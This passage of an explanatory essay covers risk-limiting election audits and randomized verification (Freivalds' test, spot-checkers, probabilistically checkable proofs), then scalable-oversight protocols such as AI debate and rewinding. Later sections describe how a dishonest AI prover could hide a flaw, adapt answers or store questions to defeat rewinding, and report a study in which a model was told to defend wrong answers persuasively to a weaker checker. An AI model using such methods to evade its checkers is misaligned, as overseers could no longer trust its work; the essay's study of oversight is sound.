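Officials can also switch to a full hand count at any time. *Assertion-Based Approaches to Auditing Complex Elections, with Application to Party-List Proportional Elections* (2021) points out that this can't raise the risk.

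An *overstatement* is a misreading that made the winner's margin look larger than it was. With $o_1$ overstatements of one vote and $o_2$ of two votes among $n$ ballots, the formula in the course notes becomes

$$P = \left(1-\frac{m}{2\gamma}\right)^{n}\cdot 1.93^{\,o_1}\cdot 26.6^{\,o_2}.$$

In Alice's election, each ballot multiplies $P$ by 0.976. A one-vote overstatement adds about 27 ballots to the sample, and a two-vote overstatement adds about 135. The two-vote error adds more because a working scanner will sometimes miss a faint mark but should almost never give Bob's vote to Alice. Without the safety factor $\gamma$, a single two-vote overstatement would force a full count. An error in Bob's favour lowers $P$, but by less than an error of the same size in Alice's favour raises it.

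### Checking until satisfied

The auditors look at the evidence after every ballot and stop when it is strong enough. With an ordinary significance test, this would break the guarantee. Suppose the candidates are tied and an auditor tests after each of ten equal batches whether the sample favours Alice. If each test alone has a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding her ahead, the chance that at least one of the ten does is about 10%. If the auditor could keep drawing ballots and testing forever, a test would be certain to find Alice ahead eventually.

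A bet shows how to avoid this. In a *ballot-polling audit*, auditors read the votes on randomly drawn ballots without comparing them with a machine record. A gambler starts with \$1. If the machines counted 60% of the votes for Alice, each ballot for Alice multiplies the gambler's money by 1.2 and each ballot for Bob multiplies it by 0.8. If the candidates are actually tied, the average multiplier is 1, so the game is fair. If Bob is ahead, the gambler loses money on average.

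A gambler who starts a fair game with \$1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching \$20, whatever rule they use for stopping, because a higher chance would make their average final fortune exceed \$1. Auditors who stop only when the gambler has \$20 therefore run a risk of at most 5%, however often they look. The mathematician Jean Ville proved the general result in 1939. The $P$ of the comparison audit is one divided by such a fortune, so officials may check it after every ballot.

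Polling audits need more ballots than comparison audits because vote shares in a small sample vary a lot by chance, even when the machines made no mistakes. At a 10% risk limit, Lindeman and Stark expect their polling audit to take 480 ballots if the winner has 55% of the vote and 3,860 if the winner has 52%. Their comparison rule needs 48 and 120 ballots in those two cases, if every sampled ballot matches its machine record and every ballot cast has a valid vote.

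The gambler can also lose money when the right candidate won. Suppose Alice got 54% of the vote, not the reported 60%. After 100 typical ballots, the gambler has $1.2^{54}\cdot 0.8^{46} \approx 0.66$ dollars, and the audit is heading for an unnecessary full count. *ALPHA* (Stark, 2022) solves this by estimating Alice's share from the ballots already drawn and adjusting the next bet to match. Each bet depends only on earlier ballots, so the game stays fair. In some examples, this reduces the sample size by five orders of magnitude.

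The same tests work for many kinds of election. The SHANGRLA method, from *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits* (Stark, 2020), scores each ballot 1 for Alice, 0 for Bob and ½ for anything else. Alice won if the average is above ½. Other voting systems need different scores, and a comparison audit bases the scores on the machines' errors, but the test is always whether an average exceeds ½.

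An editor can use the bet to test whether fewer than 10% of an AI system's claims are false. She starts at 1, multiplies by 1.089 for each true claim and by 0.2 for each false one, and stops when the product reaches 20. If exactly 10% are false, the average multiplier is $0.9\cdot 1.089 + 0.1\cdot 0.2 \approx 1$. She needs 36 true claims in a row, compared with 29 if she had fixed the sample size beforehand and allowed no false claims. But if she finds one false claim, she can continue and stop after 56 claims in total if the rest are true, and her risk of wrongly concluding that fewer than 10% are false is still at most 5%.

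### When the paper is wrong or missing

A risk-limiting audit checks how the machines counted the paper ballots, but not whether the ballots record what voters wanted. Stark requires a separate check that officials kept the ballots secure, and he doubts that printouts from touch-screen machines are good enough, since experiments found that voters rarely check them. Georgia's machines print a readable list of choices and a QR code, which the scanner counts. According to CBS News' *Secretary of State finds few discrepancies in Georgia midterm election ballot audit* (2026), the 2026 election was the last to use them. Auditors who read the printed list could catch a QR code that disagrees with it, but not a machine that printed the wrong name in both.

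Ballots can also be missing from the count. In November 2026, Latah County, Idaho, omitted more than 2,300 early votes from its reported results because nobody had plugged in a memory device. Pfannenstiel (2026), in *Idaho election officials will audit two counties that underreported votes*, reports that staff noticed when the turnout figure exceeded the number of votes. In Bannock County, 333 uncounted ballots turned up in a poll volunteer's pickup truck. If such ballots are also missing from the manifest, no sample drawn from it can include them. Stark's remedy is to find an upper limit on the number of ballots cast and count each missing ballot as a vote against the winner. If 1,000 ballots were missing from Alice's election, the auditors would count them all as votes for Bob, leaving a margin of 4,000.

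### Merced County and the 2026 midterms

Lindeman and Stark describe an audit of the 2011 mayoral election in Merced, California. The voting system couldn't report its reading of each ballot, so a graduate student wrote software to read images of all 7,120. It found the same winner as the official count, with a margin of 192 votes (2.70%). Four people each contributed two digits to the random seed. The auditors drew 198 ballots, enough to tolerate one small error in each direction at a 10% risk limit, and all of them matched the software's readings. By the formula above, this result brought the risk down to about 7.5%.

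Texas began its first statewide risk-limiting audit in November 2026, for a US Senate race with a margin of nearly 1.2 million among about 10 million ballots, or about 12%, according to Houston Public Media's *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election* (2026). At that margin, a ballot-by-ballot comparison could confirm the result at a 5% risk limit with about 52 ballots, if they all matched their machine records. Sixteen other states conduct similar audits, according to Texas Border Business' *Texas Secretary of State Begins Mandated Election Audits Following Nov. 3 Vote* (2026).

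Many audits are far larger than they need to be because officials count whole batches of ballots. Pennsylvania's 2026 audit of the governor's race compared hand counts of random batches with the machines' totals (Pennsylvania Department of State, *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election*, 2026). Georgia's 2026 hand count covered more than a million ballots in 20 contests, with a 99.98% match (Focal News, *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match*, 2026). Georgia's 2022 audit covered more than 231,000 ballot cards, but Stark (2023) calculated that his newer method, ONEAudit, would have needed about 1,300.

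In 2026, Wyoming instead tried hand-counting a fixed 5% of ballots, regardless of the margin. In Alice's election, that would mean checking 5,000 ballots when 124 are enough. If she had won by 20 votes, ten misread ballots could have turned a tie into her win, and a random 5% sample would include at least one of them only 40% of the time. Wyoming Public Media's *23 counties confirm machine tabulator accuracy after hand count audit* (2026) also reports that Campbell County found ten discrepancies, all caused by mistakes in the hand count. A hand count can correct a wrong result only if the counters make too few mistakes to change the outcome.

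### How many units would have to be wrong?

As in an election audit, a reader of any long output can ask how many of its $N$ units would have to be wrong for the conclusion to be wrong. If the smallest such number is $k^*$, then by the rule of three about $3N/k^*$ random checks that find no errors give 95% confidence in the conclusion, provided that the checker recognises errors and the output leaves nothing out. The larger $k^*$ is as a share of $N$, the more robust the conclusion.

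| Conclusion | Units | $k^*$ | Clean checks for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of 100,000 customer reviews are favourable (an AI system labelled 60% so) | 100,000 | 10,000 | 29 |
| The favourable share is between 59% and 61% | 100,000 | 1,000 | 298 |
| Most of 80 studies found a benefit (50 against 30) | 80 | 10 | 20 |
| A theorem whose proof needs all 200 steps | 200 | 1 | 190 |

The conclusion about most reviews is easy to check because only widespread errors could overturn it. If the system had misread every sarcastic review, this would matter only if there were thousands of them. The narrower claim about the same labels takes ten times as many checks. For the 80 studies, only mistakes among the 50 favourable ones could overturn the conclusion. If the checker samples only from those 50, 12 checks that find no mistakes are enough, instead of 20.

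Stark notes that election audits work because one ballot can change the margin only by a limited amount, and that without such a limit a single extreme error could make the result wrong. An average of amounts may have no such limit. If an agent reports that 100,000 orders averaged \$50, and one small order was wrongly recorded at \$2.5 million, the true average is only about \$25. A checker should therefore examine the largest orders individually before sampling the rest.

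At the other extreme, a proof that is a single chain of steps fails if any step is false. Finding a second, independent proof hardly helps the sampler. If the theorem is false, both proofs must contain an error, but if each has 200 steps and only one error, checking 20 random steps in each will catch at least one error 19% of the time. Checking 40 steps in a single proof would catch its error 20% of the time. Some schemes for supervising AI systems therefore rely on computations whose answer would stay the same if a small share of the steps were wrong.

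## Proof systems that make one flaw visible almost anywhere

A random sample catches a single critical error only if it includes the faulty unit. Sometimes the checker can instead ask a question whose answer depends on many units, so an error in any of them may change the answer. The total of the account balances, which showed the engineer that her migration had gone wrong, is a simple example, and computer scientists have found much stronger questions.

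### Freivalds' test of a matrix product

Suppose an AI system multiplies two tables of numbers, the matrices $A$ and $B$, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and reports the product $C$. $C$ has a million entries, and recomputing one takes 1,000 multiplications. With 60 million multiplications, a checker can recompute 60,000 random entries. If only one entry is wrong, she has a 6% chance of catching it.

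Rūsiņš Freivalds published a better test in 1977. The checker draws a random column $t$ of zeros and ones, computes $A(Bt)$ by multiplying $B$ by $t$ and then $A$ by the result, and separately computes $Ct$. If $C$ is the correct product, the two results agree. The test takes about three million multiplications, while computing the whole product takes a billion.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* includes the argument that the test works. Let $D = AB - C$, and suppose that $C$ is wrong, so that some entry $D_{jk}$ is not zero. Entry $j$ of $Dt$ is

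$$(Dt)_j = D_{jk}\,t_k + \sum_{i\neq k} D_{ji}\,t_i.$$

If every other coordinate of $t$ is fixed, changing $t_k$ from 0 to 1 changes this sum by $D_{jk}$, so at most one of the two values can make it zero. At least half of all vectors therefore expose the error, wherever it is and however many other errors there are.

For a small example, take

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}4&6\\10&13\end{pmatrix}.$$

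The last entry of $C$ should be 12.

| Random vector $t$ | $A(Bt)$ | $Ct$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | agree |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | agree |
| (0, 1) | (6, 12) | (6, 13) | differ |
| (1, 1) | (10, 22) | (10, 23) | differ |

Checking with 20 independent random vectors misses an error less than once in a million times. For the large matrices, this takes 60 million multiplications, the same number as the sample of entries that had a 6% chance of catching the error. As with any random check, the checker must draw the vectors only after $C$ is final.

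The engineer can improve her total in the same way. A plain total stays the same if an error adds \$50 to one account and takes \$50 from another. Instead, she can toss a coin for each customer to decide whether to include them, then add up the included balances in each database. If any balances are wrong, the two sums will differ at least half the time. If she does this ten times with new coin tosses, the chance of missing the errors is at most 1 in 1,024.

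### Searching a sorted list

In 1998 Funda Ergün and colleagues introduced *spot-checkers*, programs that test a result while reading only a small part of it. One of them tests whether a list is sorted.

Comparing random neighbours can be a poor way to check that a list is in order. Suppose a list should contain the numbers from 1 to 1,000 in order, but a program has swapped the two halves, so it runs from 501 to 1,000 and then from 1 to 500. Only one of the 999 neighbouring pairs is out of order, so a checker who compares 100 random pairs has about a 10% chance of finding it.

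Ergün and colleagues' test picks a random entry and looks it up by bisection, moving left if the number in the middle is too large and right if it is too small. In the swapped list the middle entry is 1,000, so a search for any number from 1 to 500 goes left and never finds it. One search exposes the fault half the time. Ten searches expose it 99.9% of the time and read at most 100 entries in total.

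The test works because any two numbers that the search finds must be in the right order. Their searches follow the same path until they reach an entry that either sends them in different directions or is one of the two numbers, and that entry shows that they are in order. The numbers that the search can find therefore form a sorted list. If leaving a sorted list would require deleting more than 5% of the entries, more than 5% of searches must fail, so 59 successful searches rule out that much disorder at 95% confidence.

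The test guarantees only that the list is nearly sorted. If one number is in the wrong place and searches for other numbers don't pass through it, the checker finds the error only by looking up that number, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance on each try. A fault that puts many numbers out of order becomes visible in many places, but an isolated error may still be visible in only one.

### Probabilistically checkable proofs

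Sanjeev Arora, Shmuel Safra and others proved in the 1990s that an author can rewrite any formal proof as a longer text in which even a single flaw becomes widely visible. A checker can test this text, called a *probabilistically checkable proof*, by reading a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. If the statement is false, the checker rejects at least half the time, whatever text the author supplies, and can make a mistake as unlikely as she wants by repeating the test.

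The rewriting uses an *error-correcting code*, which turns a message into a longer string, its codeword, so that the codewords of any two different messages differ in many places. One simple code records, for every group of positions in the message, whether the group contains an odd number of ones. A three-bit message has eight groups, counting the empty one. The messages 101 and 111 differ only in the middle bit, so their records differ for the four groups that include the middle position. Changing one bit of a message always changes half of its record, for the same reason that half of Freivalds' vectors expose a wrong entry.

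A dishonest author can't confine a flaw to one spot. If the author encodes a flawed derivation, the encoding violates the rules of the proof in many places, and if the author writes a text that is not close to any codeword, a separate test detects it.

The record of a 200-bit message under this simple code would have $2^{200}$ entries, so practical systems use codes that lengthen the message only by a constant factor. Even with those codes, a program has to write and read the text, because a person can't interpret individual bits.

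The larger limitation is that both the claim and the rules for each step must be exact. Lean meets this requirement, but its kernel already checks every step of a proof, so rewriting the proof for spot-checking is useful only when running the kernel would take too much computing. A person must still compare the formal statement with the intended claim. A research brief has no such rules, since whether a source supports a claim is a matter of judgement.

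### Debate between two AI systems

*Scalable oversight* is the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully check themselves. Researchers in this field often represent human judgement as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that the strongest classical proof systems assume the whole computation has a mathematical description. These systems stop working when part of the computation is a black box, such as a person or a web search.

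In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides who is right. Suppose a report's conclusion needs ten claims, each claim needs ten sub-claims, and each of those needs ten pieces of evidence. If one of the 1,000 pieces is false, checking one at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. In a debate, the opposing system names the false claim, then the false sub-claim under it, then the false piece of evidence, and the judge checks only that piece. The flaw is still in only one place, but a capable opposing system has a reason to point it out.

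Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with modest time could settle any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, provided that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Real AI systems don't. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras therefore developed *doubly efficient* debate in 2024, in which the debaters' work is also limited. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, set out the protocol for computations that consult an uncertain judge:

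1. The proposer states the probability that the next step of the computation comes out as "yes", given the results it depends on. The step may be a question to a person.
2. Each debater contributes a random number. The two numbers together determine, with the stated probability, whether the debate records a "yes" or a "no", so neither debater controls the result.
3. The critic can stop the debate and dispute the stated probability.
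4. After a dispute, the judge collects many independent answers to that one question and compares the share of "yes" answers with the stated probability. The proposer loses if the gap is too large.
5. If the critic never stops the debate, the last recorded result stands.

The judge settles at most one step, as the referee does when two providers disagree about a computation. The number of answers she needs does not depend on the length of the debate. It depends on a constant $K$, which limits how much small errors in the stated probabilities can change the final result. She needs $192\,d^2\log 100$ answers to the disputed question, where $d = 150K$, which is tens of millions even for $K=1$. The proof was not optimized to keep these constants small, but they show how far the theorem is from a usable procedure.

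Some experiments support debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites studies in which human and language-model judges were more accurate when two models debated than when the judges questioned a single model that had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In 2020 Beth Barnes described the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater may be able to build an argument whose flaw its opponent lacks the computing power to find. Suppose the opponent knows a theorem is false because it has computed a counterexample, but the debater's proof has 1,000 plausible steps. One of them must be wrong, and the opponent can only guess which. It has a 0.1% chance of guessing correctly, so the debate is no better than a random spot-check.

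Brown-Cohen and colleagues replied in 2025 with *prover-estimator debate*, which avoids the problem for arguments whose conclusions hold despite small errors in their parts. Its guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and the critic's best strategy can depend in complicated ways on what the liar does. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes both limits for the same class of arguments.

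In their protocol, the proposer breaks a claim into parts and says which are true. The critic can object that the argument is too sensitive to errors in single parts, and the proposer loses if the objection is correct. Otherwise the critic picks a part at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, so it never has to know which part is false. The debate then continues on the chosen part.

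Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the proposer says that 66 support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so the proposer is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A critic who picks one of those 66 at random has at least about a 26% chance of finding one that doesn't support the claim. If the proposer says that only 50 papers support the claim, an error about one paper could be enough to make the claim false, and the critic's chance of finding it could be as low as 2%. The protocol rejects this second argument if the agreed limit on sensitivity is four, for example.

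Suppose that judging each paper requires a similar vote among 99 further items, and judging each of those requires another. There are then 970,299 items at the bottom. The critic's random choices lead to a false item with probability at least $(17/66)^3$, about 1.7%, and each debate requires one judgement from the judge. After 174 debates, the chance of catching the lie is at least 95%.

Li and colleagues measure an argument's sensitivity by $\rho$, the inverse of the critic's guaranteed chance at one level. For the vote of 66 out of 99, $\rho$ is about 3.9. They prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do much better. With $d$ levels, a checker who wants to be right 95% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, needs at least $0.9\,\rho^d$ judgements, or 53 in this example. This holds even if an honest assistant helps her and she can see the whole structure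 of the argument.

For an argument that needs all of its 99 parts, $\rho$ is 99, and the critic's chance over three levels falls to one in 970,299. Li and colleagues consider it reasonable to reject such arguments where each part depends on fuzzy human judgement. But many outputs have this form, including a migration that a single deletion can ruin. The lower bound implies that for those outputs, the judge must read nearly everything, however the debates are arranged, unless the critic can find the flaw itself.

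### Doing without a truthful opponent

Debate also requires one of the two systems to argue for the right answer. Chen and colleagues consider this unsafe to assume because it depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which may not always be true. Their protocols use a single untrusted system, the *prover*. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had already proved in 2025 that no such protocol can work for every computation. If the result depends on all of the oracle's answers, the checker has to verify all of them.

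Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the computation is robust, as an election result is, so that its outcome can be wrong only if more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers are wrong. A checker could then sample the prover's list of answers, but the prover might change the list after learning which answers the checker wants to see. The checker would also have to repeat the whole computation to confirm that the listed answers lead to the claimed result.

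Their simplest protocol solves both with cryptography. The prover first sends a short fingerprint of the complete list of questions and answers, which fixes the list. It then gives a short cryptographic proof that the computation, run on that list, produces the claimed result. The checker asks the prover to reveal about $1/\varepsilon$ randomly chosen entries and puts those questions to the person or database herself. If a wrong result needs more than 5% of the answers to be wrong, 59 correct answers give 95% confidence in the result. The proof protects only against provers with limited computing power. Other versions by Chen and colleagues withstand a prover with unlimited computing power, but the checker's work then grows with the size of the computation.

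Chen and colleagues motivate their work with a long legal contract in which every passage must be right and needs a human judgment. Their robustness assumption fails there, because one bad passage changes the verdict. They suggest making tasks robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer, but this doesn't help with the contract. With 1,000 passages and five judges for each, a dishonest system could hide a bad passage by misreporting at most three of the 5,000 answers. The checker would have to sample about 3,160 answers for a 95% chance of catching a misreported one.

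In a second setting, Chen and colleagues need to ask the oracle only one question, even if the computation is not robust. They assume that the oracle's answers are the values of a polynomial of low degree. Two different polynomials of degree ten in one variable agree at no more than ten points, so if a list contains even one wrong value, the polynomial through it differs from the true one almost everywhere. At a point chosen at random from a million, the chance that the two agree is at most one in 100,000. A program can extend a database to such a polynomial, but a person can't replace the database, because a random point of the polynomial usually doesn't correspond to any question that she could answer.

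### Rewinding the prover

A checker who runs an AI system on her own computer can save its state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask another, so that no answer depends on the other questions. She could not do this with an outside party. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this ability in place of the cryptographic fingerprint. The prover computes a long encoded proof but doesn't send it. To read a symbol, the checker restores the prover to the moment it finished the proof and asks for that symbol. A dishonest prover that adapts its answers therefore does no better than one that writes down a fixed text.

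In the protocol, the prover writes the record of the computation in an error-correcting code, which makes one wrong step visible in many places. The record also includes the oracle's answers, but the code only lets the checker test whether the computation used them consistently. To find out whether a person would have given those answers, the checker has to ask one. As in Chen and colleagues' protocol for robust computations, a random sample of about $1/\varepsilon$ answers is enough.

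Guan and colleagues tested the protocol with images of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small classifier that guesses the digit from six randomly chosen bright pixels and is right 59.4% of the time. The computation ran the classifier many times on the same image, each time with a different random set of six bright pixels, and reported whether most of the guesses matched a proposed digit. For the typical image, between 30% and 32% of the guesses would have to change to reverse the result. The table gives medians over about 50 images, with times as multiples of the time needed to run the computation directly.

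| Answers used in the computation | Answers the checker verified | Checker's time | Prover's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 | 4,809 |
| 65,536 | 76 | 46 | 117 |
| about 4 million | 76 | 1.2 | 61 |
| about 67 million ($2^{26}$) | 80 | 0.12 | 59 |

The number of verified answers hardly changes because it depends on $\varepsilon$ and not on the size of the computation. Guan and colleagues set a far stricter standard than 95% confidence, allowing a false result to pass about once in a trillion runs. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.31, nine answers would be enough for 95% confidence.

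The experiment shows the protocol's overhead but not its usefulness. As Guan and colleagues point out, a checker who wants to know how most guesses turned out could sample about as many guesses herself without a prover. The protocol becomes necessary when the computation processes the answers further or chooses later questions from earlier answers, and the computation in their experiment did neither. They selected images for which the result was robust, so the experiment doesn't show how often real tasks are robust. They report runs only with honest provers, so only the mathematical proof supports the protocol's protection against dishonest ones.

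They also didn't count the work of saving and restoring the prover's state, although each restoration means copying a lot of data when the model is large. The guarantee fails altogether if the prover can write to storage that the checker doesn't rewind. An agent with access to a shared folder or the internet could save earlier questions there.

### A person as the checker

The protocols of Chen and Guan use a program as the checker and treat the human answers as correct by definition. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* instead uses a person as the checker and allows for human error. In its example, a conference organiser reviews an AI-written schedule. The claim that the schedule has no conflicts is divided into requirements, such as that no speaker is in two sessions at once. The organiser picks requirements at random and checks each against the records.

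Let $q$ be the largest chance that a false claim survives one correctly executed check, and $c$ the smallest chance that the organiser executes a check correctly. A false claim then passes one check with probability at most

$$\bar q = 1 - c\,(1-q).$$

The organiser starts with an evidence value of 1 and multiplies it by $1/\bar q$ after every passed check. She accepts the schedule if the value reaches 20, and rejects it at the first failed check or when she runs out of time. She accepts a false claim at most 5% of the time, however the AI system adapts its answers. The reasoning is the same as for the gambler's fortune in an election audit, so she may look at the evidence after every check.

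With 100 requirements, one of them broken, a random draw finds the broken one 1% of the time. If the organiser executes 90% of her checks correctly, $\bar q = 1-0.9\cdot 0.01 = 0.991$, and she needs

$$\frac{\ln 20}{-\ln 0.991}\approx 331.4,$$

hence 332 passed checks. If only a fifth of her questions are random draws and she uses the rest to follow up on things that look odd, the guarantee takes 1,663 passes, because the other questions have no known chance of finding a conflict.

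A sound schedule would almost never pass this review. If the organiser wrongly flags a satisfied requirement in 10% of checks, all 332 checks pass with probability $0.9^{332}$, or less than one in a trillion. Even if only one check in 100 produced a false alarm, a sound schedule would pass about 4% of the time. To accept 95% of sound schedules, she could raise at most one false alarm in about 6,500 checks. She would do better to read all 100 requirements twice, which takes 200 checks and catches a single broken one 99% of the time if her mistakes are independent.

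Freivalds' test needs far fewer checks because each one exposes an error at least half the time. At the same 90% reliability, six passed checks are enough for the 5% limit, although a correct product would pass all six only 53% of the time if every mistake in checking looked like a failure. In the paper's example, with $20\times 20$ matrices, the person is about 99% reliable on each test and the AI system answers adequately 99% of the time. Five tests keep the chance of accepting a wrong product below 3.3% and accept a correct one at least 91% of the time. Four tests would accept wrong products too often, and six would reject too many correct ones to meet the paper's target of 90%.

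Multiplying the matrices directly would be a perfect test if people never made mistakes, but in the example its limit for wrong products is 6.2%, which misses the 5% target. The comparison depends on assumptions about how tiring each task is, and direct multiplication would meet both targets if it were half as tiring as assumed.

The study's simulations used language models in both roles, with no human participants, and the model acting as checker asked its own questions instead of following the protocol. Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended deliberately wrong answers to 198 graduate-level science questions, and the checker, the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted 12 of them. When Sonnet was also told that its checker was a smaller model and to keep its defence convincing, Haiku accepted 18, a difference that could be due to chance. On harder questions that Sonnet answered in good faith, Haiku accepted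 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged but only 25% of its right ones.

These figures don't measure how reliably a person would carry out the checks. The paper cites one 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each human judge saw a single step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.
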